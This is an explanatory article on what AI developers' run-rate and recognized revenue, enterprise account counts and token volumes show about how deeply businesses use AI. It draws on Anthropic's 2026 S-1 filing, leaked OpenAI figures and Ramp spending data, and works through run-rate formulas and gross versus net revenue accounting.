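# What AI Companies' Revenue, Customer Counts and Token Volumes Show About How Deeply AI Is Used

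## What the revenue, account and token figures are

Large language models are programs that produce text, computer code and other output in response to instructions, and their developers sell access to them. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Google makes Gemini. News reports often cite how much money such a company would take in over a year at its current pace, how many large customers it has, and how much text its models process. These figures come from the company's invoices and server logs, so they don't directly show how deeply customers use AI, though people cite all three as evidence that it has become part of ordinary work.

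### What the companies sell

The simplest product is a subscription, where a person or firm pays a fixed monthly price to use a model through an app, up to some limit. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists current monthly prices of $20 for Claude Pro, $100 or $200 for the Max plans, which have higher limits, and $25 per person for a standard Team seat billed monthly.

Developers mostly buy access another way, through an application programming interface (API), which lets software call a model. Anthropic charges for this by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word, with separate prices for input and output. Opus 5.5, which it sells for complex coding and professional work, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with discounts for repeated input and for work that can wait.

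Large organizations usually sign enterprise agreements that combine the two, with a price per seat plus model use billed at API rates. Deloitte, the consulting firm, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

AI companies make many of their sales through other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their cloud platforms, so a firm can buy it on an account it already has. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces. An AI company can count the full price of such a sale as revenue (gross counting) or only its own share (net counting), and the choice changes how much revenue it reports.

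In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from consumption charges, which rise and fall with model use, according to Sacra. Subscriptions brought in the other 21%. The consumption share matters partly because of the spread of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent fixing a bug may call the model again and again as it reads files, edits them, runs tests and checks its work. A customer's bill can therefore multiply while the number of people using AI there stays the same.

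### The four figures

**Run-rate revenue** is recent sales, usually from about a month, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Customers have not paid Anthropic that much in any twelve-month period, and the company cautions that the figure is neither a forecast nor revenue in the accounting sense.

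**Recognized revenue** is what a company records in its accounts for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic recognized $16.956 billion for July to September 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) multiplies that quarter by four to get about $68 billion a year. That is $13 billion less than the $81 billion run rate because the run rate reflects sales in October, after further growth.

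**Enterprise account counts** are the numbers of customers whose spending passes some threshold. As of September 30, 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic also publishes counts for higher thresholds.

**Token volume** is the amount of text that a company's models process. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months. In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still under study. Sacra puts the whole search at 210 million tokens, which Google's API processes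 in less than half a second. Token volume is therefore a poor guide to how much a given piece of work matters.

### Who publishes which figure

For most of 2026 the public knew Anthropic's revenue from single sentences in its press releases. In May, for example, the company announced a $65 billion funding round and mentioned that its run-rate revenue had crossed $47 billion. The programmer Willison (2026), who collected these statements on his blog, argued against dismissing them just because they came from Anthropic. He wrote that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and that the real numbers would become public anyway once the company filed to sell shares.

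The figures have since been published, and they support what he said. Anthropic recognized $11.555 billion in revenue for April to June, an annual rate of about $46 billion, which is very close to what the company had announced in the middle of that quarter.

The document that made the check possible is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a company first offers its shares to the public. Anthropic submitted it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on October 26, 2026. Drafts had already leaked, but Nolan called the filing the first detailed look at the company's finances. An amendment on November 2 added the third quarter, and another on November 10 added the October run rate. The shares began trading later that month after a record $81.3 billion offering, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares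 jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). (That the sum raised nearly matches the run rate is a coincidence, and an easy one to trip over.)

A filing deserves more trust than a press release, because a company is legally liable for misstatements in it. But the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, as a notice on the cover of this one states, and the third-quarter accounts are unaudited. The run rate, the most quoted number in the filing, is based on internal data that no outside party has verified.

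Recent figures for OpenAI's revenue come from unnamed people, and they conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios story from the end of September, put the company's annual recurring revenue, roughly the same measure as annualized revenue, near $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gave about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from the end of September. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported $10 billion for the quarter, citing a person familiar with what OpenAI had told investors.

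The $10 billion quarter makes the $50 billion figure easier to believe. A pace of $70 billion a year is about $5.8 billion a month, so September would have had to supply well over half of the quarter's revenue. That is possible, since Mills's sources also said that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July, but it seems unlikely. A pace of $50 billion implies a little over $4 billion in September, which is more plausible. Perhaps the Axios sources counted something that the others left out. We can't tell without the formula behind each leaked figure, and a $20 billion disagreement about the same company in the same month suggests that a single leak is weak evidence.

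### Consequential workflows

Suppose all these numbers were exact. They would still be amounts of money, customers and text, and the claim people want to support with them is about something else, namely whether work now depends on AI. A consequential workflow is a recurring process in which AI output changes a decision, a payment, a product or a running system, so that an error or an outage has effects. Four questions help to decide whether a particular use qualifies:

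- How often does it run?
- Does a person check the output before it takes effect?
- What depends on it?
- How hard would it be to do without?

Take two uses that each cost $1,000 a month at Anthropic's list prices. In one, a marketing department of forty people has standard Team seats at $25 each and drafts its copy with Claude. In the other, a payments company has an agent running on Opus 5.5 fix faults in its live system. Say that a typical fix makes the agent read 4.5 million tokens, because it goes back over the same files many times, and write 100,000. That is $18 for the reading and $2 for the writing, and fifty fixes a month come to $1,000. (The quantities are made up, and the sum ignores the discount for repeated input.)

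The marketing department uses AI far more often. Its forty people may each ask for several drafts a day, while the payments company's agent makes two or three fixes. But the agent's work may be checked less. A marketer reads every draft and rewrites it or throws it out before any customer sees it, which catches most mistakes. At the payments company, the $1,000 is the same whether an engineer reads each change line by line or the change goes live as soon as some automated tests pass.

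The two differ most in how much harm a mistake can do. A bad draft wastes a few minutes, but a bad change to a payment system can charge customers twice or prevent them from paying.

If Anthropic had an outage, the marketers would go back to writing their own copy, a bit more slowly. The payments company could also carry on for a while, since code already in its system keeps running when the model is unavailable. Repairs to the code would stop, but payments would continue. How much the lack of repairs hurts depends on whether the company still employs engineers who know the code. By contrast, a model that decides live whether each payment looks fraudulent would have to be replaced within seconds.

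By the definition, fixing the payment system is a consequential workflow and drafting the copy isn't, but the type of task doesn't settle the question. If a food retailer published a model's product descriptions, including allergy information, on its website without anyone reading them first, that copy would qualify. An agent's fixes would not qualify if they stayed in a test version that was never released. Anthropic's accounts would contain only $1,000 of subscription revenue and $1,000 of consumption revenue, with no record of how the model's work was used.

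### From capability to consequence

Arguing from revenue that AI is important to the economy requires showing that a model can do a task, that someone pays to use it, that the use becomes routine, and that the routine use has consequences. Each of these can be true without the next, and the published figures provide much more evidence about some than about others.

**Capability** is mostly measured by tests of whether a model can do a given piece of work. Revenue adds a little indirect evidence, since customers tend to stop paying for something that fails. This evidence is weak because firms also pay to find out whether a model is good at a job.

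Run-rate and recognized revenue measure **payment** directly and well, but customers don't always pay for permitted or intended use. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Willison cited an Axios report in which an unnamed consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. The client is also unnamed, and the story may be exaggerated. As Willison calculated, multiplying that month by twelve would add $6 billion to a run rate, which includes accidental spending as well as spending on useful work.

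**Routine use** shows up partly in account counts and partly in token volumes. A customer that has spent $100,000 in a year is probably doing more than experimenting, but the threshold applies to the total, so a firm that ran one expensive two-month pilot and then stopped would still be counted. Net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then, is more direct evidence. Anthropic's is about 900%, and customers who were only trying things out would not, as a group, spend nine times as much a year later. Token volumes grow when people use a model every day, but they also grow when one team gives an agent a longer task, and a total for the whole company combines the two. Deloitte's figure of 470,000 employees counts everyone with access, whether or not they use it.

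None of the four figures measures **consequence**, so evidence for it has to come from customers. Sacra gives the example of PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, which reported cutting an underwriting workflow from ten weeks to ten days. This is the right kind of evidence, but PwC packages Claude into the services it sells to clients, so it has a strong incentive to present its best case. The reduction in days also doesn't show how many applications went through the new process or whether a person checked the results.

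AI use can also have consequences without generating revenue. Sacra cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's own team of 15 chip designers uses Claude for engineering work, which no customer pays for. Firms can also build on open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and work done with it adds nothing to Anthropic's or OpenAI's model sales. Price cuts can also lower revenue without reducing use. Anthropic estimates that its own cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

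## Three readings of the same figures

Revenue can overstate the useful work AI does, because some spending is accidental, or understate it, because some work is never paid for. Some people who look at these figures think both errors are minor and treat revenue as the best available evidence of real use. Others think revenue overstates how far firms depend on AI. A third group thinks it understates what AI is doing, because so much of the activity isn't billed. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some of the best data supports two of them at once.

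### Revenue as evidence of real use

A firm that pays for AI is spending money it could have used elsewhere, on tasks it chose itself. That makes its spending better evidence of use than a survey, where a manager loses nothing by exaggerating, or a benchmark, which tests tasks that researchers picked. A single payment doesn't prove much, but payments that continue and grow are stronger evidence.

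The way AI companies sell their models strengthens the argument. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who pay by use can cut back without breaking a contract, which is a risk for investors but makes revenue better evidence that people use the product. A firm with a three-year software license may keep paying for something nobody opens, while a firm that pays per token has a smaller bill as soon as its staff and agents stop calling the model.

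Anthropic's filing is the fullest statement of this case. Besides the retention figure of about 900%, it contains a count of customers worth at least $100,000 a year that went from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, noted. The filing also has an answer to the suspicion that only programmers care. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, the company told investors that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, spread faster than its coding agent, Claude Code, had at the same age. (Cowork had the advantage of launching to customers who already knew Claude Code.)

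If customers are paying less than the service costs to provide, high sales could reflect a subsidy as much as usefulness. This was a fair worry in late 2025, when Anthropic took in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in about two dollars, by Tully's figures. The company fell back to an operating loss in the third quarter, after buying $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, so a subsidy can't be ruled out, but it is no longer plausible that customers want Claude only because investors pay most of the bill.

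If revenue reflects real use, it should also depend on how good the models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's revenue this way. It more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors': people disliked several versions of Opus, Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. Anthropic's price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since adding back the estimated $600 million in lost revenue would raise third-quarter growth only to about 52%.

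I expect customers who buy AI for show to care less about quality than this, so the slowdown is some evidence of real use. But it is better evidence of how customers choose between suppliers. If a firm moves its coding agent from Claude to Astra, Anthropic's revenue falls, but the firm depends on AI as much as before. Total revenue across the developers would be a better test, but the leaks about OpenAI are too inconsistent to calculate it with confidence.

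*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in September that she would like to stop counting tokens and have enterprise customers pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then earn nothing when an agent spent an hour failing to fix a bug, and its revenue would track the number of finished tasks much more closely. Her wish implies that today's bills include a good deal of unfinished work.

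If this reading of revenue is right, paid use should survive budget scrutiny. Firms would trim the waste and keep the rest, and spending would spread to other departments as models improved at other kinds of work. The second half of 2026 has been a mild test. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, can see what its customers spend on AI. Its top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, according to Roytburg. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that total AI spending on the platform had reached a new peak by October. Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department had also grown from under 1% to about 13% in four months.

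### Revenue as an overstatement of depth

Kharazian draws a gloomier conclusion from his own data. His autumn series of posts, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, questions the thesis used to justify building data centers. It holds that demand for AI is close to unlimited, so businesses will either pay more for smarter models or use so much more of them that the price won't matter. Kharazian sees too little of either. October's peak was only 1.65% above September, a pace of about 22% a year. That would be strong growth in most industries, but it is far below what the thesis implies.

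Kharazian's biggest concern is how concentrated the revenue is. About 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the businesses in his data, and most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. He calls the group highly correlated, meaning that whatever makes one of them cut its spending is likely to affect the others. The median firm on Ramp spends about $16 per employee per month, less than the price of one Claude Pro subscription.

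Firms that spend heavily may still use AI deeply, but a large total is very weak evidence about the typical firm, and "AI has become part of ordinary work" is a claim about typical firms. Ramp's data also cover only its own customers, and a large company that buys Claude through its Amazon or Microsoft cloud account may not show up there as an AI buyer. Anthropic's run rate for October was about a fifth above its average pace for the third quarter, while its token sales to Ramp's customers grew by half a percent that month. Perhaps most of the growth came in September, or from companies outside Ramp's data.

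Most of the money also comes from engineering teams, which accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could classify in October. Anthropic's filing shows a similar pattern, with Enterprise users who don't write code averaging under $75 a month, as Rijo noted. Paul Kedrosky, an economist who thinks AI is a bubble, told the journalist Derek Thompson why this could mislead. He argued that the boom in revenue from coding agents may be a "sugar high", in which programmers adopt the agents quickly, revenue jumps, and growth falls to a much lower rate once most programmers have them.

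His argument depends on programming being unusual, and in some ways it is. The work is already text on a computer, and automated tests can often check the result within minutes. Insurance adjusters and nurse managers have nothing quite like that, so rapid adoption among programmers could be a poor guide to adoption in other professions.

Token volumes can also include waste. In the spring of 2026 some companies encouraged heavy AI use for its own sake, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens. Some firms set up dashboards that ranked employees by tokens consumed, which gave employees a reason to run the model whether or not their work needed it. Roytburg reported that Amazon and Meta scrapped their rankings in May, and Kharazian has since heard of companies that steer staff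 away from the most expensive models by default.

Doug O'Laughlin, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks organizations are learning to use AI the way they usually learn to use a new technology, by spending too little, then too much, then cutting back too far, according to Elezea's *The Great AI Cost Panic of 2026* (2026). If he is right, the spring figures overstated useful work, but figures from the months of cutting back may understate it.

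The critic Ed Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, looks at where the money comes from. Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 fiscal year was around $34 billion, and about $24 billion of that came from OpenAI. Much of what cloud companies report as AI revenue therefore depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relied heavily on investors, can keep paying. Zitron also denies that growth in AI revenue is accelerating. He is right about Anthropic's third quarter, when growth slowed from an extraordinary rate but remained very high.

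Zitron's numbers are a good reason not to add the cloud companies' AI revenue to the developers' revenue, since money a customer pays OpenAI can go on to Microsoft and be counted in both. They are weaker evidence about how people use AI. *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026) describes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment with single-digit billions in return. He must mean profit, because Anthropic alone recognized nearly $17 billion of revenue in one quarter. But a technology can be a terrible investment and still change how people work. Britain's railways ran even though many of the people who invested in them in the 1840s lost their money.

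Stronger evidence against deep use would be a lack of results at the firms that buy AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees zero financial payoff for corporate America outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate worry about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

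Slok's observation fits the overstatement view well, but low spending could also explain it. A firm that spends $16 per employee per month shouldn't expect a visible change in profit, however good the models are. We can infer from the lack of gains across the economy that most firms don't use AI deeply, but not what happens at the few that do.

Ramp has also tested the claim that agents work around the clock without people. If they did, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and the weekend share would rise. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly tokens instead fell in under a year from 9.8% to 6.3%, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

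I find this convincing as far as it goes, but I have two reservations. A fully automatic support agent would also be less busy on Sundays if customers mostly write in on weekdays. And supervised work can be consequential, such as when an engineer approves an agent's fix to a payment system.

People who think revenue overstates depth should expect revenue growth to slow sharply once most programmers have agents, with no other profession driving growth on the same scale. They should also expect the median firm to keep spending a few dollars per employee. Their boldest prediction is that firms could cut AI budgets substantially and lose little output, whereas people who take revenue as evidence of real use have to predict that such cuts would hurt output.

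### Revenue as an understatement of what AI does

When prices fall, revenue can stay nearly flat while use grows quickly. In October the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21%, while their spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the average price drop applied to both companies, the number of tokens these customers bought must have grown 27% to 29% that month. Kharazian lists falling prices among the risks to the AI trade, and they are a risk for shareholders. But the same figures point to rapid growth in firms' use of AI, at least in tokens.

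A task can cost less because token prices have fallen, or because a newer model needs fewer tokens or fewer attempts. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At that rate, a customer who switched would have to run about two-thirds more tasks to keep the bill the same. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describes the price of a given level of AI performance as falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history.

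A falling token price can also mean weak demand, a possibility that *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) raised in October. A month later, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the cost of renting the specialized chips (GPUs) that run AI models had risen over the year while token prices fell. If customers were losing interest in AI, chip rents should have fallen too. Their rise suggests that tokens got cheaper because of competition and better engineering while the total amount of computing went up. This isn't conclusive, because developers also rent chips to train new models, and Zitron would add that investors' money pays for many of those rentals.

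Free use doesn't appear in revenue. Economists often estimate the value of free online services by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving one up for a month. If a student would want $30 to go without a free chatbot, it is worth $360 a year to that student but earns the developer no subscription revenue. Across hundreds of millions of users, the missing value could be very large. Skeptics distrust these estimates because they rest on hypothetical answers rather than payments, which is the same reason holders of the real-use view prefer invoices. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show how much AI affects work, since someone might value a chatbot at $30 a month only for settling arguments about films.

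Open-weight models create another gap, though its size among American businesses is uncertain. Roytburg reported that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. The true figure may be higher, because a firm that pays Cursor probably doesn't think of itself as using Moonshot's model, but nothing suggests that open models rival the paid ones among American businesses. The gap should be wider in China, where many leading developers publish their models' weights.

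The last gap, and potentially the most important, is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models. Epoch AI has reported a steep rise in OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents, work that earns no revenue until it leads to something the company can sell. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around such use. In his summary, the core of the business is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. If the plan works, the industry's most consequential use of AI will be work that no customer is billed for. The leading developers also have models stronger than any they sell, and these earn nothing however much the companies use them internally.

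That is a serious argument, but it is hard to test. Someone who holds it can attribute flat revenue to cheaper tokens or hidden internal work, and can treat rising revenue as the visible part of something larger. The argument is of little use unless it leads to predictions that could fail. If it is right, the number of completed tasks should keep climbing through months when revenue stalls, and developers' own research should speed up before their sales do. If completed tasks went flat along with revenue, the overstatement view would be the better one.

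### Where the readings part

Falling prices are consistent with each reading, so they don't settle the dispute alone. Six other questions are more useful for telling the readings apart.

- **How do companies calculate and count their revenue?** The more of the growth that comes from gross counting, or from run rates built on one unusually good month, the stronger the case for overstatement.
- **How many customers are behind it?** Revenue from a few hundred similar start-ups and revenue from thousands of unrelated firms can add up to the same total. Only the second would support a claim about the economy as a whole.
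- **What do the tokens buy?** The understatement view needs token growth to mean more finished work. If the extra tokens mostly come from agents that reread the same files or from staff chasing a place on a leaderboard, volume is no better a guide than revenue.
- **Do surveys of firms and workers agree with the invoices?** Surveys are easy to exaggerate in, but they reach people who use AI for free and firms that have never bought it.
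- **What does paid use do to the work?** This is the most direct test. If firms that spend heavily finish more work or better work, and would struggle without the models, then the money is good evidence of depth. If they could stop tomorrow and hardly notice, it isn't.
- **Does revenue move before the economy does?** People who trust revenue expect it to give early notice of large changes. On the understatement view, notice could come late or not at all, because the first big effects would happen inside the developers, and on the overstatement view revenue could give a false alarm.

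## How run-rate revenue is calculated and counted

If AI revenue had grown mostly because of how companies calculate it, that alone would show that revenue overstates how deeply AI is used. A company can base its run rate on one unusually good month, or count the full price of a sale as revenue even when it shares the proceeds with a partner. Anthropic's method allows the first, and Anthropic openly does the second, so readers can estimate roughly how much each matters. OpenAI's method has become public only in pieces. In the autumn of 2026, the public figure for its revenue fell by $20 billion in nine days, although nothing suggests that its customers spent less.

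### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of consumption sales by 13 and adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) posted this formula in May, quoting Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who got it from an unnamed source. According to Ehsan, Anthropic's November filing uses the same method.

Suppose a small company sold $5 million of model use in the last 28 days and $1 million of subscriptions in the last month. Multiplying the model use by 13 gives $65 million a year, and multiplying the subscriptions by 12 gives $12 million. The company's run rate is therefore $77 million, even if it has existed for only three months.

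The 28 days probably have to do with weekends. Any 28 days in a row contain four of each weekday, while calendar months vary. February 2026 had 20 weekdays and October had 22, so a company that sold the same amount every weekday, and nothing at weekends, would seem to grow by 10% between the two if it multiplied each month by 12. (Thirteen windows make only 364 days. At Anthropic's size the missing day is worth about $175 million.)

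If consumption made up 79% of sales in October, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, the $81 billion run rate would include roughly $64 billion from consumption and $17 billion from subscriptions. The consumption figure would be based on about $4.9 billion of sales in 28 days, and the subscription figure on about $1.4 billion in a month.

Unlike subscribers, consumption customers pay less when their staff go on holiday. If use fell by 40% in the last week of December and otherwise held steady, the 28-day total would drop by 10% and Anthropic's run rate would drop by more than $6 billion, even if no customers left. Anthropic mentions holiday usage in the filing as one reason the figure can fluctuate.

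A customer's mistake can also inflate the run rate. The $500 million that one client reportedly ran up by accident in a single month would have added $6.5 billion under this formula, if all of it was billed by use and fell inside one window. That is about 14% of the $47 billion run rate Anthropic was announcing at the time. Usage-based revenue is the part of the run rate that follows actual use most closely, but one unusual month can distort it.

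OpenAI's method looks similar but is less clear. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes it as the money from active subscriptions in some period, such as a month or a quarter, plus a yearly projection of customers' use based on recent data. Whether that period is a month or a quarter matters a lot when sales are changing quickly.

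### What one good day can do

OpenAI's advertising business is the clearest case of a window problem. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ads in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $1 billion. In early December the finance chief, Sarah Friar, put it at $3 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the $3 billion dates from just after a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on November 30, and that the pace before the holidays was $2 billion.

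EconoTimes doesn't give the window behind the $3 billion. It may have been Cyber Monday alone, and it's easy to see what would follow if it was. Say that advertising brings in a steady amount every day, equal to $2 billion a year, and that Cyber Monday brings in half as much again. The same sales then give these run rates:

| Window ending on Cyber Monday | Run rate |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $3.00 billion |
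| 7 days | $2.14 billion |
| 28 days | $2.04 billion |
| 91 days | $2.01 billion |

With Anthropic's 28-day window, the jump from $2 billion to $3 billion would nearly disappear. If only the last of the 28 days was unusual, Cyber Monday would have to bring in 15 times a normal day's revenue for the run rate to reach $3 billion. Either OpenAI used a short window, or the weeks before Cyber Monday were also strong.

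Some of the rise is surely real, since the business went from $1 billion to $2 billion in under three months and at that rate would have passed $3 billion some time in January anyway. But the figure comes from the middle of the Christmas shopping season, so separating the trend from the seasonal increase would take a later figure, such as one for February.

Advertising also makes OpenAI's revenue a worse measure of how deeply people use AI at work, because what merchants pay for ads depends on how many ChatGPT users see them and how much those users shop. At $3 billion, ad revenue would be about 6% of the company's total. That share is small enough to ignore for now, but it is growing.

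### Why the run rate is higher than the accounts

Even with a sensible window, a growing company's run rate will be higher than the revenue in its accounts, because the accounts cover a whole period, including the early months when sales were lower, while the run rate is based only on the end of that period.

Suppose sales grow by the same percentage every day. At the start of the period they come in at a yearly pace of *A*, and by the end the pace has multiplied by *G*. When a fraction *t* of the period has passed, the pace is *A* × *G*^*t*. Averaging this over the whole period gives

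average pace = *A* × (*G* − 1) / ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm. This average is the recognized revenue, scaled up to a year. The closing run rate is *A* × *G*. Dividing the closing run rate by the average pace gives

closing run rate / annualized revenue = ln *G* / (1 − 1/*G*)

Growth alone raises the run rate above annualized revenue, even when the accounting is sound. If sales don't grow, the two are equal. If the pace of sales rises by 10% over the period, the run rate is about 5% higher than annualized revenue. If the pace doubles, the run rate is 39% higher, and if it grows ninefold, the run rate is nearly two and a half times as high.

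Fast growth largely answers the common complaint that AI companies' run rates far exceed their recognized revenue. Dong (董), in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese-language article on Bloomberg's reporting, presents it as striking that Anthropic recognized about $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025 while announcing a run rate above $9 billion. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the end of 2024. A company whose run rate grows ninefold in a year should end the year with a run rate almost 2.5 times its revenue for that year, and Anthropic's was only about twice as high.

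The formula is more useful in reverse, for predicting a company's revenue between two dates from its run rate on each. The prediction can then be checked against the revenue the company later reported. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) lists most of the early run rates needed, and later news reports supply the rest.

| Company and period | Opening run rate | Closing run rate | Revenue predicted by steady growth | Revenue reported |
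|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.087 billion | $1 billion | $0.37 billion | about $0.38 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | $3.6 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $9 billion | $30 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $65 billion | $71 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $29 billion | $50 billion | $9.7 billion | about $10 billion |

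The dates are approximate. For example, Anthropic announced the $30 billion figure on April 6, and the $65 billion figure is from some time in July. The 2024 revenue is the 2025 revenue divided by 12, because Mills reported twelvefold growth.

The year that doesn't fit is 2025, when Anthropic took in about $1 billion more than steady growth predicts. Part of the difference comes from the window. A run rate based on the last 28 days describes the pace of about two weeks earlier, and at 2025's rate of growth that is roughly 8% below the pace on the final day. Allowing for this raises the prediction to about $4.0 billion. (It also raises the 2024 prediction to about $0.41 billion, which is slightly too high, so the near-perfect match in that row is partly luck.)

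The rest of the gap is probably due to growth early in the year. If the run rate had risen from $1 billion to $9 billion by the same number of dollars every month, revenue for the year would have been $5 billion. The actual figure lies between the totals for the two growth paths, which fits percentage growth slowing while the dollars added each month increased.

Revenue well below the prediction would be more worrying than revenue above it. It would mean that growth came in a burst at the end, that the closing run rate rested on an unusual month, or that the company had counted the two figures in different ways. Anthropic's figures show no such shortfall in any of the four periods. The first quarter of 2026 is the most interesting because Ed Zitron had been extremely skeptical of the $30 billion figure, as Willison noted in May. The $4.7 billion that Anthropic later reported for the quarter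 is slightly more than we would expect if the $30 billion figure were accurate.

The $71 billion run rate for September 30 is Ehsan's own calculation, and if Ehsan derived it from third-quarter revenue, its agreement with that revenue is not independent evidence. If the figure is right, though, it shows that comparing quarters can be misleading. Anthropic's recognized revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. If sales had been growing steadily at that rate, the run rate would have reached about $82 billion by the end of September. Most of the increase had probably happened by July, when the run rate passed $65 billion, and the run rate rose only about 9% over the rest of the quarter. It rose about 14% in October.

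The October jump is the weakest part of the $81 billion figure. A month of 14% growth after a quarter of 9% growth could be an acceleration or just a good month, and one window isn't enough to tell. Anthropic expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply, according to Ehsan.

### Who books a sale made through a partner

A run rate also depends on whose sales it includes. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company's marketplace. The cloud company keeps part of the money and passes the rest to the AI developer. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) uses this example from accounting professor Francine McKenna to explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

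Anthropic uses gross counting, which means it records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. The cut averages about 16%, according to the Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, so Anthropic would show $100 of revenue and $16 of expense. Under net counting, it would show $84 of revenue and no expense for the cut. Both methods leave $84, so profit is the same.

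OpenAI counts certain partner sales net. Patience estimates that OpenAI gets about 20 cents of each dollar of sales through Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI would record about $20 for the same $100 purchase.

US accounting rules allow both methods, but companies can't simply pick the more flattering one. The choice depends on which company is the main provider of the service. McKenna points to who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic treats the cloud companies as distributors of a service it provides, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the provider. The size of the cuts makes this believable, since a partner that keeps 80 cents of every dollar is probably doing much more than taking orders.

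### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

The difference between gross and net counting became news because of a leaked revenue figure. On September 29, Mills reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. Reuters and other outlets published similar figures. The figures came from information OpenAI had given investors.

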